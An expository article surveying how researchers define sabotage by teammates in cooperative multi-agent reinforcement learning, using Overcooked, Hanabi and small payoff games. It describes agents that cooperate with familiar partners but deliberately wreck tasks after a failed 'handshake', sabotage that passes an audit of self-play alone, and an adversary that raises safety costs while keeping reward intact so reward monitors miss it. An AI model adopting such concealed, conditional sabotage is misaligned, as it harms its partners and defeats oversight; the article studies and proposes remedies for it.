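# Defining sabotage by a teammate in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

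## What does it mean for a teammate to underperform on purpose?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together, and all of them receive the same reward. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have repeatedly found trained agents that ruin the task even though this lowers their own reward, mostly in experiments where the training procedure also pursued another goal, such as making the agents differ from one another. They call this behaviour sabotage, or self-sabotage, but do not agree on what the word covers.

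Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup, fetch a dish, fill it and serve it. Each serving earns every player 20 points. In the smallest kitchens, one cook can stand in front of the dish dispenser and prevent its partner from serving any soup, however well the partner cooks. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, saw trained agents do this to unfamiliar partners, with whom they scored 1.25, compared with 240 with the partners they had trained for.

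The blocked dispenser alone does not show whether this is sabotage. A cook might stand there because it never learned anything better, but 240 points is a dozen soups, so these cooks knew the job. A bug might also freeze a cook on one tile. Such a bug would normally hurt every partner equally, although it is possible that only unfamiliar partners trigger it.

Habit is harder to rule out. In the same kitchen layout, Lauffer and colleagues took a cook that scored 240 with its training partner and searched for partners it played badly with. One weakness they found came from an innocent difference in habits. The cook's policy relied on everyone walking clockwise around the kitchen, but the new partner walked counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to move. The search lowered the score to 4.6, barely above 1.25. A low score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a saboteur from a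 cook with different habits.

A teammate's preferences can have the same effect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent that had learned to make onion soup ignored the tomatoes and produced worthless mixed soups. It would be odd to blame only the player who fetched tomatoes for that result.

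### The formal setting

The simplest cooperative task is a table of payoffs. In an example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), two agents each pick A or B at the same time. Both receive 10 if the picks match and 0 if they differ.

A kitchen needs a richer model, because there each action changes the situation for the next one. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, a paper on training agents to work with strangers, use a decentralised Markov decision process. Besides the agents themselves, it has these parts:

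- a set of states, and a distribution p₀ from which the starting state s₀ comes;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted;
- a reward function R, the same for everyone;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: it gives every action a probability in every situation. The teammate is the agent whose behaviour is in question. The ego agent must work with the teammate, and is usually the one in training. Write π for the teammate's policy and σ for the policy of whoever plays alongside it. Their return from s₀ is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

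V(s₀ | π, σ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the combination of actions that the agents take there. The expectation averages over chance in the environment and in both policies.

A best response to the teammate is a partner policy that makes this return as high as possible, averaged over starting states:

BR(π) ∈ argmax over σ of E[ V(s₀ | π, σ) ], with s₀ drawn from p₀.

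From here on, every return is one earned by a pair of agents. The definition does not require the best return to be high. If a cook walks to the only plate dispenser at the start and never leaves, even the best response to that cook serves no soup.

Self-play here means that a teammate plays with the partner it trained with, or with its best response, though many papers use the term more narrowly for an agent that trains with copies of itself. In cross-play, a teammate plays with a partner it did not train with. The 240 points in the kitchen are a self-play score, and the 1.25 is a cross-play score.

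So far every agent sees the whole state, but players in a card game with private hands see only part of it. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard extension for such cases, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives only its own observation at each step, and its policy depends on the history of its own observations and actions. The definitions of return and best response do not change. Overcooked does not need the extension because both cooks see the entire kitchen, though neither sees the other's policy.

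Many tasks have several solutions that work equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. Each of these solutions is a convention, like driving on the left or driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers, in which two players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They play twice, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. Two strangers have no way to agree on the first pull. If both choose at random, they match one time in ten, so a mismatch in the first round isn't evidence that either player acted in bad faith.

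### Working with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates with partners it never met in training. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language-model agents on a version of the problem, Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005 and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. Training agents together, the usual method, does not solve the problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) notes that agents trained this way often do very well with each other but badly with anyone else.

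Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions behind the problem. First, the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Second, the learner cannot change how its teammates work, though its actions may influence theirs. Third, the teammates are collaborative, meaning that they may have their own aims but those aims do not conflict with the common task. The survey's example is a footballer who dribbles when the team would normally expect a pass. He may seem to be playing against the team when he has actually spotted a chance to score.

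Under the third assumption, an ad hoc agent should not expect to meet a saboteur. Wang and colleagues make this assumption quantitative. They count a teammate as competent if it and its best response together reach a return of at least K from the start of the task, where K is a threshold that someone has to choose. They assume that every partner in the final evaluation is competent in this sense.

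Saboteurs arise during training, when researchers automatically generate many kinds of partner for an ego agent to practice with. One family of methods, adversarial diversity, rewards a teammate for high returns in self-play and low returns in cross-play, in the hope that it will discover a new convention. But in a cooking game, the teammate can also get a low cross-play return without a new convention, by standing in front of the plates.

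### A game with three actions

Kitchens are too complicated for working through definitions by hand, so the running example will be a much smaller game that Wang and colleagues devised for their tests of sabotage. Two agents simultaneously choose H, T or S, where S stands for sabotage, and both receive the payoff shown in the table.

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
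| **S** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The reward is 1 if both agents play H or both play T, and 0 if one plays H and the other plays T. If either agent plays S, both receive −1 and the episode ends immediately; otherwise it lasts five steps. The state is the full history of both agents' actions, so a teammate can react to anything its partner has done.

Wang and colleagues count 341 states in which the game is still running. Only the four combinations of H and T let play continue, so there is 1 state before the first step, 4 before the second, then 16, 64 and 256. Without discounting (γ = 1), the best possible return is 5, for five matches. The worst is −1, because the first S ends the game.

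The two example plays below are not from the ROTATE paper, but their arithmetic uses the numbers in its table. In both, the ego agent does not know the teammate and plays sensibly. It starts with T, sees what the teammate played, and copies that from then on.

If the teammate always plays H, the first step is a mismatch and gives a reward of 0. The ego agent then switches to H and receives a reward of 1 on each of the remaining four steps, for a return of 4. A partner that had known the convention would have received 5, so the wrong guess reduced the return by 1.

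Now suppose the teammate opens with H and keeps playing H only if its partner also opened with H; otherwise it plays S. The opening again yields 0. At the second step the ego agent switches to H, the teammate plays S, and the episode ends with a return of −1. This teammate also earns 5 with a partner that opens with H, so the same wrong guess lowers the return by six points. After the mismatch, nothing the ego agent did could have prevented this loss.

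The two teammates act identically at the first step, and they earn the same return when each is paired with its best response. They differ only in what they do after an unfamiliar partner makes a mistake.

### What depends on the definition

Wang and colleagues argue for removing saboteurs from an ego agent's practice partners because the agent should not expect to meet them in ad hoc teamwork and because they are bad partners to learn from. With the conditional teammate above, for example, an ego agent that opens with T receives −1 whatever it tries next, so it gets no evidence that copying its partner's last move is a good idea, whereas the always-H teammate rewards copying four times.

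But a trainer can also discard too many teammates. As Wang and colleagues point out, a competent teammate with whom the ego agent scores badly is often valuable, because that teammate probably follows a convention the ego agent has yet to learn. A filter that removes every teammate with low returns would remove the counterclockwise cook as well as the one at the plate dispenser.

The same problem affects robustness tests, in which an adversary looks for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses. Lauffer and colleagues ran such a test on seven agents in a game where two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour. When the adversary's only goal was to lower the agent's reward, it collected no coins, and all seven agents scored zero. The experimenters could see which agents were brittle only when they used an attack that ruled out sabotage, under which scores on the same game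 ranged from 0 to 0.96.

A definition of sabotage matters most for detection, because someone has to label the examples used to evaluate a detector. If the label is "low return with a stranger", the detector will flag people who only follow a different convention, such as walking the other way round a kitchen. An auditor who looks only at a teammate's play with its usual partner will pass the conditional teammate, because it scores a perfect 5 there.

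The literature offers four candidate definitions of a saboteur:

- It is a teammate that acts so as to make the team's return as low as possible.
- It is a teammate that cooperates with its training partner but ruins the task on purpose when it plays with a stranger.
- It is a teammate whose policy is a best response to no possible partner, which is the behaviour that Lauffer and colleagues' training constraint excludes.
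- It is a teammate that leaves the team in states from which no partner could reach a set return, though Wang and colleagues reserve the word "sabotage" for training objectives that reward such behaviour.

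## Is a saboteur simply a teammate that minimises the team's return?

In the simplest definition, a teammate sabotages the task when its policy makes the team's return as low as possible. This can mean at least three things, depending on which ego agents the definition covers and how low the return must be. Here, V(π, σ) is the team's return when teammate π plays with ego agent σ, averaged over starting states.

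- In the fixed-partner version, π is a saboteur if V(π, σ) equals the minimum over π′ of V(π′, σ), where σ is the one ego agent it is playing with.
- In the every-partner version, the same equation has to hold for every possible σ.
- In the shortfall version, V(π, σ) only has to be lower than the maximum over π′ of V(π′, σ), which is the most that any teammate could have earned with σ.

The three definitions pick out different saboteurs in the three-action game. (I derived the returns below from the game's payoff table; Wang and colleagues do not report them.) As before, the ego agent opens with T and then copies its partner. A teammate that opens with S earns −1 with this ego agent and with every other one, so it meets all three definitions. The conditional teammate, which punishes anyone who did not open with H, also earns −1 here, but it earns 5 with a partner that opens with H, so it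 fails the every-partner version. The always-H teammate earns 4, whereas a teammate that always played T would have earned 5, so always-H is a saboteur under the shortfall version, which seems absurd.

### Why the definition works in zero-sum games

Return minimisation comes from work on games between opponents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to beat opponents that other researchers had already trained. In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It lies contorted on the ground, which gives the runner unusual observations that lead its policy to choose bad actions.

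Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed during the attack, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the runner as part of the environment. A standard learning algorithm can then approximate the minimum return, which is probably why the fixed-partner version is so common in later work.

The blocking game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A blocker that minimises the runner's return is maximising its own, so it is just trying to win. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, each player also has a strategy that guarantees it at least a certain expected return, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. If an adversary pushes a player's expected return below that value, the player's policy has a weakness that a better policy would avoid.

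Neither point holds when the players share a reward. A teammate that minimises its partner's return also minimises its own. The return that a player can guarantee itself may also be so low that we learn nothing about the player when it gets that return. In the three-action game, every ego agent gets −1, the worst return in the game, with a teammate that opens with S, so no ego policy can guarantee more. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for a similar reason, that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving. Lauffer and colleagues' coin-collecting agents illustrate the problem, as they all scored zero against an adversary that only lowered their reward.

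### What a compromised teammate optimises

Researchers who study the robustness of cooperative teams adopted the objective anyway. They want to know how much damage one compromised member can do in the worst case, so it is reasonable to assume that this member minimises the team's return. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested this in a StarCraft II battle with a team of five units. They trained one unit's policy to minimise the discounted sum of team rewards, while the other four kept the policies they had learned for winning.

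Over 500 games the average reward fell from 20.00 to 9.39, and the win rate from 99.8% to 0%. The compromised unit walked away from its team at the start and hid until the others were nearly beaten. It then approached the enemy and usually died.

But Lin and colleagues also had the same unit act at random, which lowered the reward to 11.10 and the win rate to 3.4%. Random play therefore accounts for 8.90 of the 10.61 points lost under the optimised policy, or about 84%. Judged by the team's reward, a unit with a broken controller would look almost as bad as one trained to lose, with a gap of 1.71 points between them.

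Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also assume an adversary that minimises the team's expected return, but they let it pick which agents to attack at each step. One reason is that when a single agent acts badly, the others may still complete the task. This also matters for defining sabotage, because a teammate can try to do harm and leave the return mostly intact.

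*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, gives the attacker the negative of the team's reward but lets it change at most K actions, because an unlimited attacker would destroy the team entirely. The attacker therefore minimises the return only over behaviours that depart from normal play at most K times. How much this restricts it depends on the game. In the three-action game, K = 1 is enough to reach a return of −1, since a single S at the first step ends the episode. In a kitchen, one wasted step barely lowers the return.

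In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues distinguish several goals for a compromised agent. It can lower its own reward, push its teammates' choices as far as possible from what they would otherwise have been, or minimise the whole team's reward, which they call a zero-sum attack. Under a single shared reward, an agent that lowers its own reward lowers the team's by the same amount. Disrupting teammates need not lower the team's reward, since they might change everything they do and still finish the task. Across three environments, the attacks reduced the team's reward by between 33% and 89.6%.

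In Li, Guo and colleagues' *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), a single adversarial agent has its own reward function and learns to steer the other agents into actions that are jointly as bad for them as possible. Most of the visible mistakes may then come from the honest members of the team.

A bad teammate can also be defined more broadly, without reference to an objective. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) takes the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where a Byzantine component may behave in any way. Such a component might minimise the system's performance, but it might also just produce noise.

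The most direct challenge to defining sabotage as return minimisation comes from Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study teams that have to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Their adversary raises the safety cost as far as it can without reducing the task reward by more than a small tolerated amount, so that anyone who monitors only the reward will not notice. It distorts what some of the agents observe but does not change any agent's policy. Zhu and colleagues report that this produces much higher safety costs than earlier attacks did, while preserving the task reward.

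A complete reward function would arguably have included the safety cost, but relying on this makes the definition only as good as the reward function. Even with the cost included, this adversary would not count as a return minimiser, because it deliberately leaves the task reward alone when it could have lowered that too.

### The same teammate with different partners

Return depends on both players, so under the fixed-partner version the same teammate can qualify as a saboteur with one partner but not with another. Gleave and colleagues, for example, tested the same fallen adversarial blocker, with its policy unchanged, against a second runner that was identical to the first except that it could not see the blocker's position. This runner won 99% of the time. It was not a better runner in general, since a normal blocker beat it in 78% of games and beat the runner that could see in 47%.

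The fixed-partner version can also classify a teammate as a saboteur because of its partner's play. If the ego agent opens with S in the three-action game, every possible teammate earns −1, so they all minimise the return, including always-H.

Requiring the minimum return with every partner avoids this, but makes the definition far too narrow. In the three-action game, only a teammate that always opens with S qualifies. If it might open with H or T, some ego agent will sometimes match it and earn more than −1 on average. So a teammate that plays H once and S from then on is not a saboteur by this standard, even though no ego agent can earn more than 0 with it.

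In other games, no policy meets the every-partner version of the definition. In Albrecht and colleagues' matching game, the worst teammate for a partner that always picks A is one that always picks B. That teammate is the best possible one for a partner that always picks B, so no policy is worst for both partners.

The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because trained policies rarely reach an exact minimum. The cooks that blocked the dish dispenser in Lauffer and colleagues' kitchen averaged 1.25 points with unfamiliar partners, or one soup in every 16 games. A cook that never left the dispenser would have scored 0, so strictly speaking these cooks did not minimise the return. Counting them as saboteurs means choosing how far above the minimum a saboteur's return may be.

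### Half the potential, or another convention

The definition seems to need a large tolerance to cover a teammate that does damage without ruining the task completely. For example, a teammate in the three-action game might flip a coin between H and T at every step. Any partner that avoids S will match it half the time, and the pair will earn 2.5 on average, which is half the maximum and well above the minimum. Similarly, a cook might serve six soups when it could have served twelve. If it holds back on purpose, most people would call that sabotage, and a saboteur that wanted to avoid attention might well behave like this.

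Neither strict version classifies the coin-flipper as a saboteur. The shortfall version does when the partner always plays T, because an always-T teammate would have earned 5 there. But it also does so for every teammate that has not learned the task well. The coin-flipper might be a saboteur or just untrained, since an untrained policy could behave the same way.

Setting a threshold on the return somewhere in between does not help. Suppose the ego agent always plays T. With this partner, always-H earns 0, which is less than the coin-flipper's 2.5. Yet always-H cooperates perfectly with any partner that plays H, earning 5. Any threshold high enough to classify the coin-flipper as a saboteur will therefore classify always-H as one too.

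At least the strict definitions do not count always-H as a saboteur in this case, because it earned 0 when −1 was possible. But −1 was possible only because the game has an S action. In the matching game, a teammate that always picks A earns 0 with a partner that always picks B, and 0 is the minimum. So even on the strictest reading of the fixed-partner version, a teammate can count as a saboteur merely because it learned the other convention.

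Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work, which they say defines sabotage as minimising the return with partners other than the teammate's best response (a behaviour discussed in the next section). Under that definition, whether a teammate counts as a saboteur depends on the partner it happens to have. They would rather judge it by how well it could do with the best possible partner from the same situation, so a low return with the ego agent does not by itself count against a practice teammate.

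### Replacing return with regret

If the choice of partner causes so much trouble, one might compare the return with what the teammate can earn with its best response. Wang and colleagues call the difference cooperative regret:

CR(σ, π) = V(π, BR(π)) − V(π, σ).

This initially seems like an improvement, at least for someone who wants to generate challenging teammates but not useless ones. A teammate that opens with S earns −1 with its best response and −1 with the ego agent, so its regret is 0, and a search for high regret would not favour it.

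This reasoning fails in a small game in the appendix to their paper. The ego agent chooses A or B, the teammate chooses X or Y, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the ego agent plays A with probability p. If the teammate plays X, the pair earns 5 either way. No partner could do better, so the regret is 0. If the teammate plays Y, the pair earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or p on average. The best response to Y is to always play A, which earns 1, so the regret is 1 − p.

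A teammate that maximises regret plays Y unless the ego agent always plays A, a case the appendix does not discuss. Both regrets are then 0, so the criterion does not favour either action. A teammate that can randomise still always plays Y when p is below 1, because playing Y with probability q gives it a regret of q(1 − p), which is highest at q = 1. But Y also minimises the return with every ego agent, since the pair earns at most 1 when the teammate plays Y and always earns 5 when it plays X.

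Regret fails here because it measures how much a better partner would gain with the same teammate. With X, the partner's choice has no effect, so there is nothing to gain. Regret leaves out the four or more points that the pair loses because the teammate chose Y. The shortfall version includes them because it keeps the ego agent fixed and varies the teammate, but it has the problems described above.

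High regret is also a poor sign of sabotage. With the partner that always plays T, always-H has a regret of 5 and the coin-flipper has a regret of 0. Regret is sometimes unavoidable even with well-meaning teammates. Wang and colleagues describe a one-step task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An ego agent that doesn't know which teammate it has will have positive regret with at least one of them.

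To keep regret maximisation from producing teammates like the one that plays Y, Wang and colleagues add to the regret the return that the teammate earns with its best response, multiplied by a weight λ. In the small game, X then scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ. X scores higher when λ exceeds (1 − p)/4, so any weight above one quarter is enough, whatever the ego agent does. The extra term favours X because the most a partner can earn is 5 with X and only 1 with Y.

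## What is self-sabotage, and why does it appear only with strangers?

In the card game Hanabi, two players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each numbered from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, so each depends on a limited number of hints from the other. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives. If it loses all three, the game ends with a score of 0.

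*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu et al., 2023) contains one of the earliest accounts of self-sabotage. Cui and colleagues trained agents that scored almost 24 with copies of themselves and almost exactly 0 with one particular other agent. They scored 0 by throwing lives away. Cui and colleagues counted a sabotage each time an agent played a card that, given the hints so far, could not fit on any stack. This happened between 1.14 and 2.36 times per game on average, depending on the other agent. An ordinary Hanabi agent playing with a copy of itself does this 0.057 times per game, through mistakes and risky bets.

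The count probably understates the problem. The lowest figure, 1.14, comes from agents that trained against a bot that preferred colour hints. A colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable, so these agents played cards they knew nothing about, and the strict count does not always include such plays. Lost lives show the problem more clearly, as the sabotaging agents were responsible for losing 2.67 of the three lives per game.

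### What the training was meant to find

Cui and colleagues wanted a varied set of partners for testing ad hoc teamwork. Agents rewarded for acting differently from each other can easily earn that reward through trivial differences. In Cui and colleagues' example, a humanoid robot wiggles a finger at a different moment instead of learning a new way to walk. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial when the same best response works for both teammates, because an ego agent learns nothing new from the second teammate.

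Adversarial diversity uses returns to rule out superficial differences. Suppose a trainer wants several teammates π₁, π₂ and so on, each with its own partner σ₁, σ₂ and so on. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximise

Σᵢ V(πᵢ, σᵢ) − w Σᵢ≠ⱼ V(πᵢ, σⱼ),

where w is the weight on cross-play. Each teammate plays some games with its own partner and learns from the normal reward. It plays other games with another teammate's partner and learns from the reward with its sign reversed. If two teammates follow compatible conventions, their cross-play return is high, and the objective pushes one of them towards a different convention.

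Researchers have built several methods on this idea. In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) use a method called LIPO to train a whole population at once. They prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, so they use incompatibility to measure diversity. They report that agents trained with such populations were more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

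Rahman and colleagues' method, BRDiv, gives every teammate its own best response and puts the returns of all pairings in a table, with self-play returns on the diagonal and cross-play returns elsewhere. It maximises each self-play return and the gaps between that return and the cross-play returns in the same row and column. With two teammates, the objective equals three times the total self-play return minus twice the total cross-play return.

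In some games, the objective produces teammates with different strategies, as intended. Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv on a small grid where two agents earn a reward by meeting in any of the four corners. In one run, BRDiv produced four teammates that each headed for a different corner, while a comparison method produced several that headed for the same one. Sabotage could not have lowered the BRDiv teammates' cross-play returns, because two agents that go to different corners already earn 0, the lowest return in that game.

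*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives another example, in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. With three moves each, random players find one kind of solution a quarter of the time and the other 1 time in 64. Ordinary training settles on the easier solution, but with a penalty on cross-play, the second pair that Sarkar and colleagues trained consistently found the harder one.

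### Why ruining the game pays

Self-sabotage becomes a problem when an agent can see what its partner does. The following calculation is not in any of the papers. In the three-action game, suppose a teammate's own partner always plays H, and the other partner in the population is the ego agent that opens with T and then copies. A teammate that always plays H earns 5 in self-play and 4 in cross-play, so it contributes 5 − 4w to the objective. The conditional teammate, which plays S after a partner fails to open with H, earns 5 in self-play and −1 in cross-play, so it contributes 5 + w.

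The conditional teammate therefore does better at any positive weight. Its threat does not lower its self-play score, because its partner there always opens with H and never triggers the threat. Sarkar and colleagues argue more generally that a strong self-play policy leaves behaviour unspecified in the many states that self-play never reaches, so an agent can learn to ruin the game in those states with almost no loss in self-play.

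They also show where the objective departs from its purpose. Suppose we score a set of conventions by how well its best member does with each partner the ego agent might later meet. Adding a convention then raises the score by at least the probability of meeting that convention times the gap between its self-play return and its highest cross-play return with the existing set. Adversarial diversity maximises this gap and leaves out the probability. A saboteur has a very large gap, but Sarkar and colleagues would not expect the ego agent to meet one.

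### Handshakes

An agent that cooperates with one partner and sabotages another usually has to tell them apart. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal it uses a handshake. In their Overcooked example, one cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner has learned to pick the plate up, but any other cook keeps fetching onions. If the plate has not moved, the first cook sabotages the game. Both cooks may otherwise divide the work in the same way, so the low cross-play return is not evidence of a new convention.

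A handshake can be an ordinary move. In the three-action game, the conditional teammate uses the opening move, which both players have to make anyway. It would cooperate fully with an unfamiliar partner that happened to open with H, so "stranger" here means a partner that fails the handshake.

The Hanabi agents seem to have learned to recognise themselves rather than the agent they trained against. Cui and colleagues trained them with a simpler version of LIPO, using self-play for about three quarters of the games and a fixed opponent, the repulser, for the rest. The trained agents still made 1.57 sabotages per game with other agents they had not trained against. Cui and colleagues describe the trained agents' scores with nearly every partner as close to zero, but two of the four agents in the published table scored about 10 with a bot that favours hints about card numbers.

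### A two-part test

These accounts suggest a behavioural definition. A teammate π self-sabotages if it meets two conditions:

- its return with its intended partner is high;
- its return with other partners is as low as any teammate could make it, or nearly so.

This test, unlike return minimisation, excludes a teammate that opens with S in the three-action game, because that teammate does not do well with any partner. The conditional teammate meets both conditions when the stranger opens with T. Always-H fails the second condition, because even with a partner that always plays T it earns 0 rather than −1.

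However, like return minimisation, the test fails when honest incompatibility already gives the lowest possible return. It still classifies as saboteurs the always-A teammate in the matching game and the teammates that walk to different corners of Rahman and colleagues' grid.

Cui and colleagues recognise that low cross-play scores are not enough to show deliberate sabotage. The cause could also be incompatible conventions, or brittle policies that collapse when play departs even slightly from self-play. They say they have no general way to identify unreasonable play, so they count unplayable cards. That works well in Hanabi because you can tell from the rules and hints together when a card cannot fit. A kitchen has no equally clear sign, since a cook might have a good reason to stand in front of the plates for a few seconds.

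### Making strangers look like partners

If sabotage depends on recognising a stranger, an obvious remedy is to make recognition useless. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, does this by exploiting the hidden cards in Hanabi. An agent that has seen a particular sequence of hints and plays could be holding many different hands, and the likely ones depend on who made the earlier moves. At each step of training:

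1. The agent chooses an action based on what it has seen so far.
2. With some probability, the algorithm imagines that the repulser made all the earlier moves. It draws a hand that would fit, applies the agent's action, lets the repulser reply and reverses the sign of the rewards.
3. Otherwise, it draws a hand by assuming that an earlier version of the agent made those moves. The agent itself then plays the reply, and the rewards keep their normal sign.
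4. The real game continues from the agent's action, unaffected by the imagined one.

The agent therefore cannot tell from the history which kind of reward to expect. Playing a card that cannot fit is now a bad idea, because the agent might be playing with itself. An unfamiliar hint can still be worthwhile if the agent would understand it and the repulser would not.

Under this method, sabotages fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 per game, about the rate of ordinary mistakes, while self-play scores stayed around 24. The agents also appear to have learned real conventions. In cross-play, one agent trained to differ from the number-hinting bot scored 2.21 with that bot but 19.84 with the colour-hinting bot, while its sabotaging counterpart scored 0.00 and 1.09 respectively. I find this the most convincing evidence in the paper, because an agent that had only learned to ruin games with strangers would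 not be expected to do well with either bot.

ADVERSITY needs a turn-based game in which everyone sees every action, a simulator, and a lot of computing power. Sarkar and colleagues argue that it would not help in Overcooked, because the cooks see the whole kitchen and there is no hidden information to reinterpret. Cross-play can also lead to situations that self-play could never produce, which would reveal that the partner is a stranger.

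Their own method, CoMeDi, changes which situations occur in self-play. It trains conventions one after another and adds a third kind of game, called mixed play. For a random number of steps, each player's action comes at random from either the new convention or the most compatible earlier one. The agent does not learn from this phase. Then, without notice, both players switch to the new convention for the rest of the game, and the agent learns from the normal reward. A failed handshake might now mean that the agent is about to play with its own partner, so sabotage could lower the agent's own reward.

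The three-action game shows how large this loss can be. Suppose the new convention opens with H, the earlier one opens with T, and the switch comes after the first step. Both players will have opened with H only a quarter of the time. In those cases, two conditional teammates earn 4 over the remaining steps. Otherwise, one of them plays S and they earn −1, so their average is 0.25. Two always-H teammates earn 4 regardless of how the game opened. A later switch leaves fewer steps in which to lose reward, so mixed play needs enough weight for the loss to exceed the gain from sabotage in cross-play.

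Sarkar and colleagues tried different weights in a game where two players on a five-space line have two turns to land on the same space. A player can easily sabotage the game by stepping off the line, which ends it with a large penalty. The table shows results for the second convention Sarkar and colleagues trained.

| Weight on mixed play | Self-play (best possible 2.0) | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line |
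|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

At a weight of 0.25, the players no longer stepped off the line, but they still made poor moves to lower the cross-play score. Eliminating the most obvious sabotage is therefore weak evidence that sabotage has stopped. At a weight of 1, 24% of cross-play games earned a perfect score, so the new convention had become too similar to the first. A weight of 0.5 worked best, although the game is small enough to try several weights.

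Mixed play also appeared to help agents cooperate with people. In a study with 25 players in one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained on conventions from CoMeDi served 3.68 dishes on average, while one trained on conventions from cross-play minimisation alone served 2.48.

Sarkar and colleagues point out that mixed play relies on a penalty for repeating a handshake. Without one, agents can repeat the handshake at every step. After the switch to self-play, both players give the signal and cooperate, while in cross-play the stranger still fails to give it, so agents can again sabotage strangers without hurting their self-play results. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the game or penalizing them, which a designer can do in a simulation but probably not among people in a real kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues later found CoMeDi agents sabotaging in both Overcooked and their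 own coin-collecting game.

### Sabotage without recognising anyone

Lauffer and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on handshakes. In one of their games, one player chooses row A or B while the other simultaneously chooses column C, D or E. Both receive the payoff shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible pair of conventions is (A, C) and (B, E). Each earns 1 in self-play, for a total of 2, and the cross-pairings, A with E and B with C, each earn 0. Replacing C with D lowers the self-play total only to 1.9, but it lowers the cross-play total from 0 to −1, because B with D earns −1.

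If the objective counts each cross-pairing once, the sensible conventions score 2 and the alternative scores 1.9 + w, so the alternative scores higher whenever w is greater than 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues do not give this threshold, but they used a weight of 0.25 in their experiments, which gives the alternative a score of 2.15. The alternative also scores higher under BRDiv's formula, by 7.7 to 6.

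Choosing D is a bad move, because C gives a higher reward whichever row the partner chooses. But the player who chooses D has not recognised a stranger, since the game has only one observation and there is nothing to see before acting. Making self-play and cross-play look alike therefore cannot help. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that both Cui and colleagues' method and CoMeDi fail in games like this.

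The objection seems right for CoMeDi, because the game lasts a single step and mixed play has no later phase in which to punish sabotage. But CoMeDi keeps earlier conventions fixed, so the result depends on which one it finds first. If it starts with (B, E), a cross-play weight above 0.1 again favours (A, D) over (A, C). If it starts with (A, C), the best second convention is (B, E), and nobody plays D.

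I'm less convinced that the objection applies to ADVERSITY. It was not designed for simultaneous moves, and Lauffer and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. Cui and colleagues also train in seven rounds, with the probability of reversed rewards starting at 25% and reaching zero by the fifth. Once no rewards are reversed, D has no advantage over C, so the final agent should have no reason to play D. But in a game this simple, the agent might also lose the incentive to keep a different convention.

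Lowering w below 0.1 solves the problem in this game, because playing D reduces the self-play payoff by 0.1. But the right weight depends on the payoffs, and in the three-action game no positive weight removes the conditional teammate's threat, because the threat doesn't reduce the self-play payoff.

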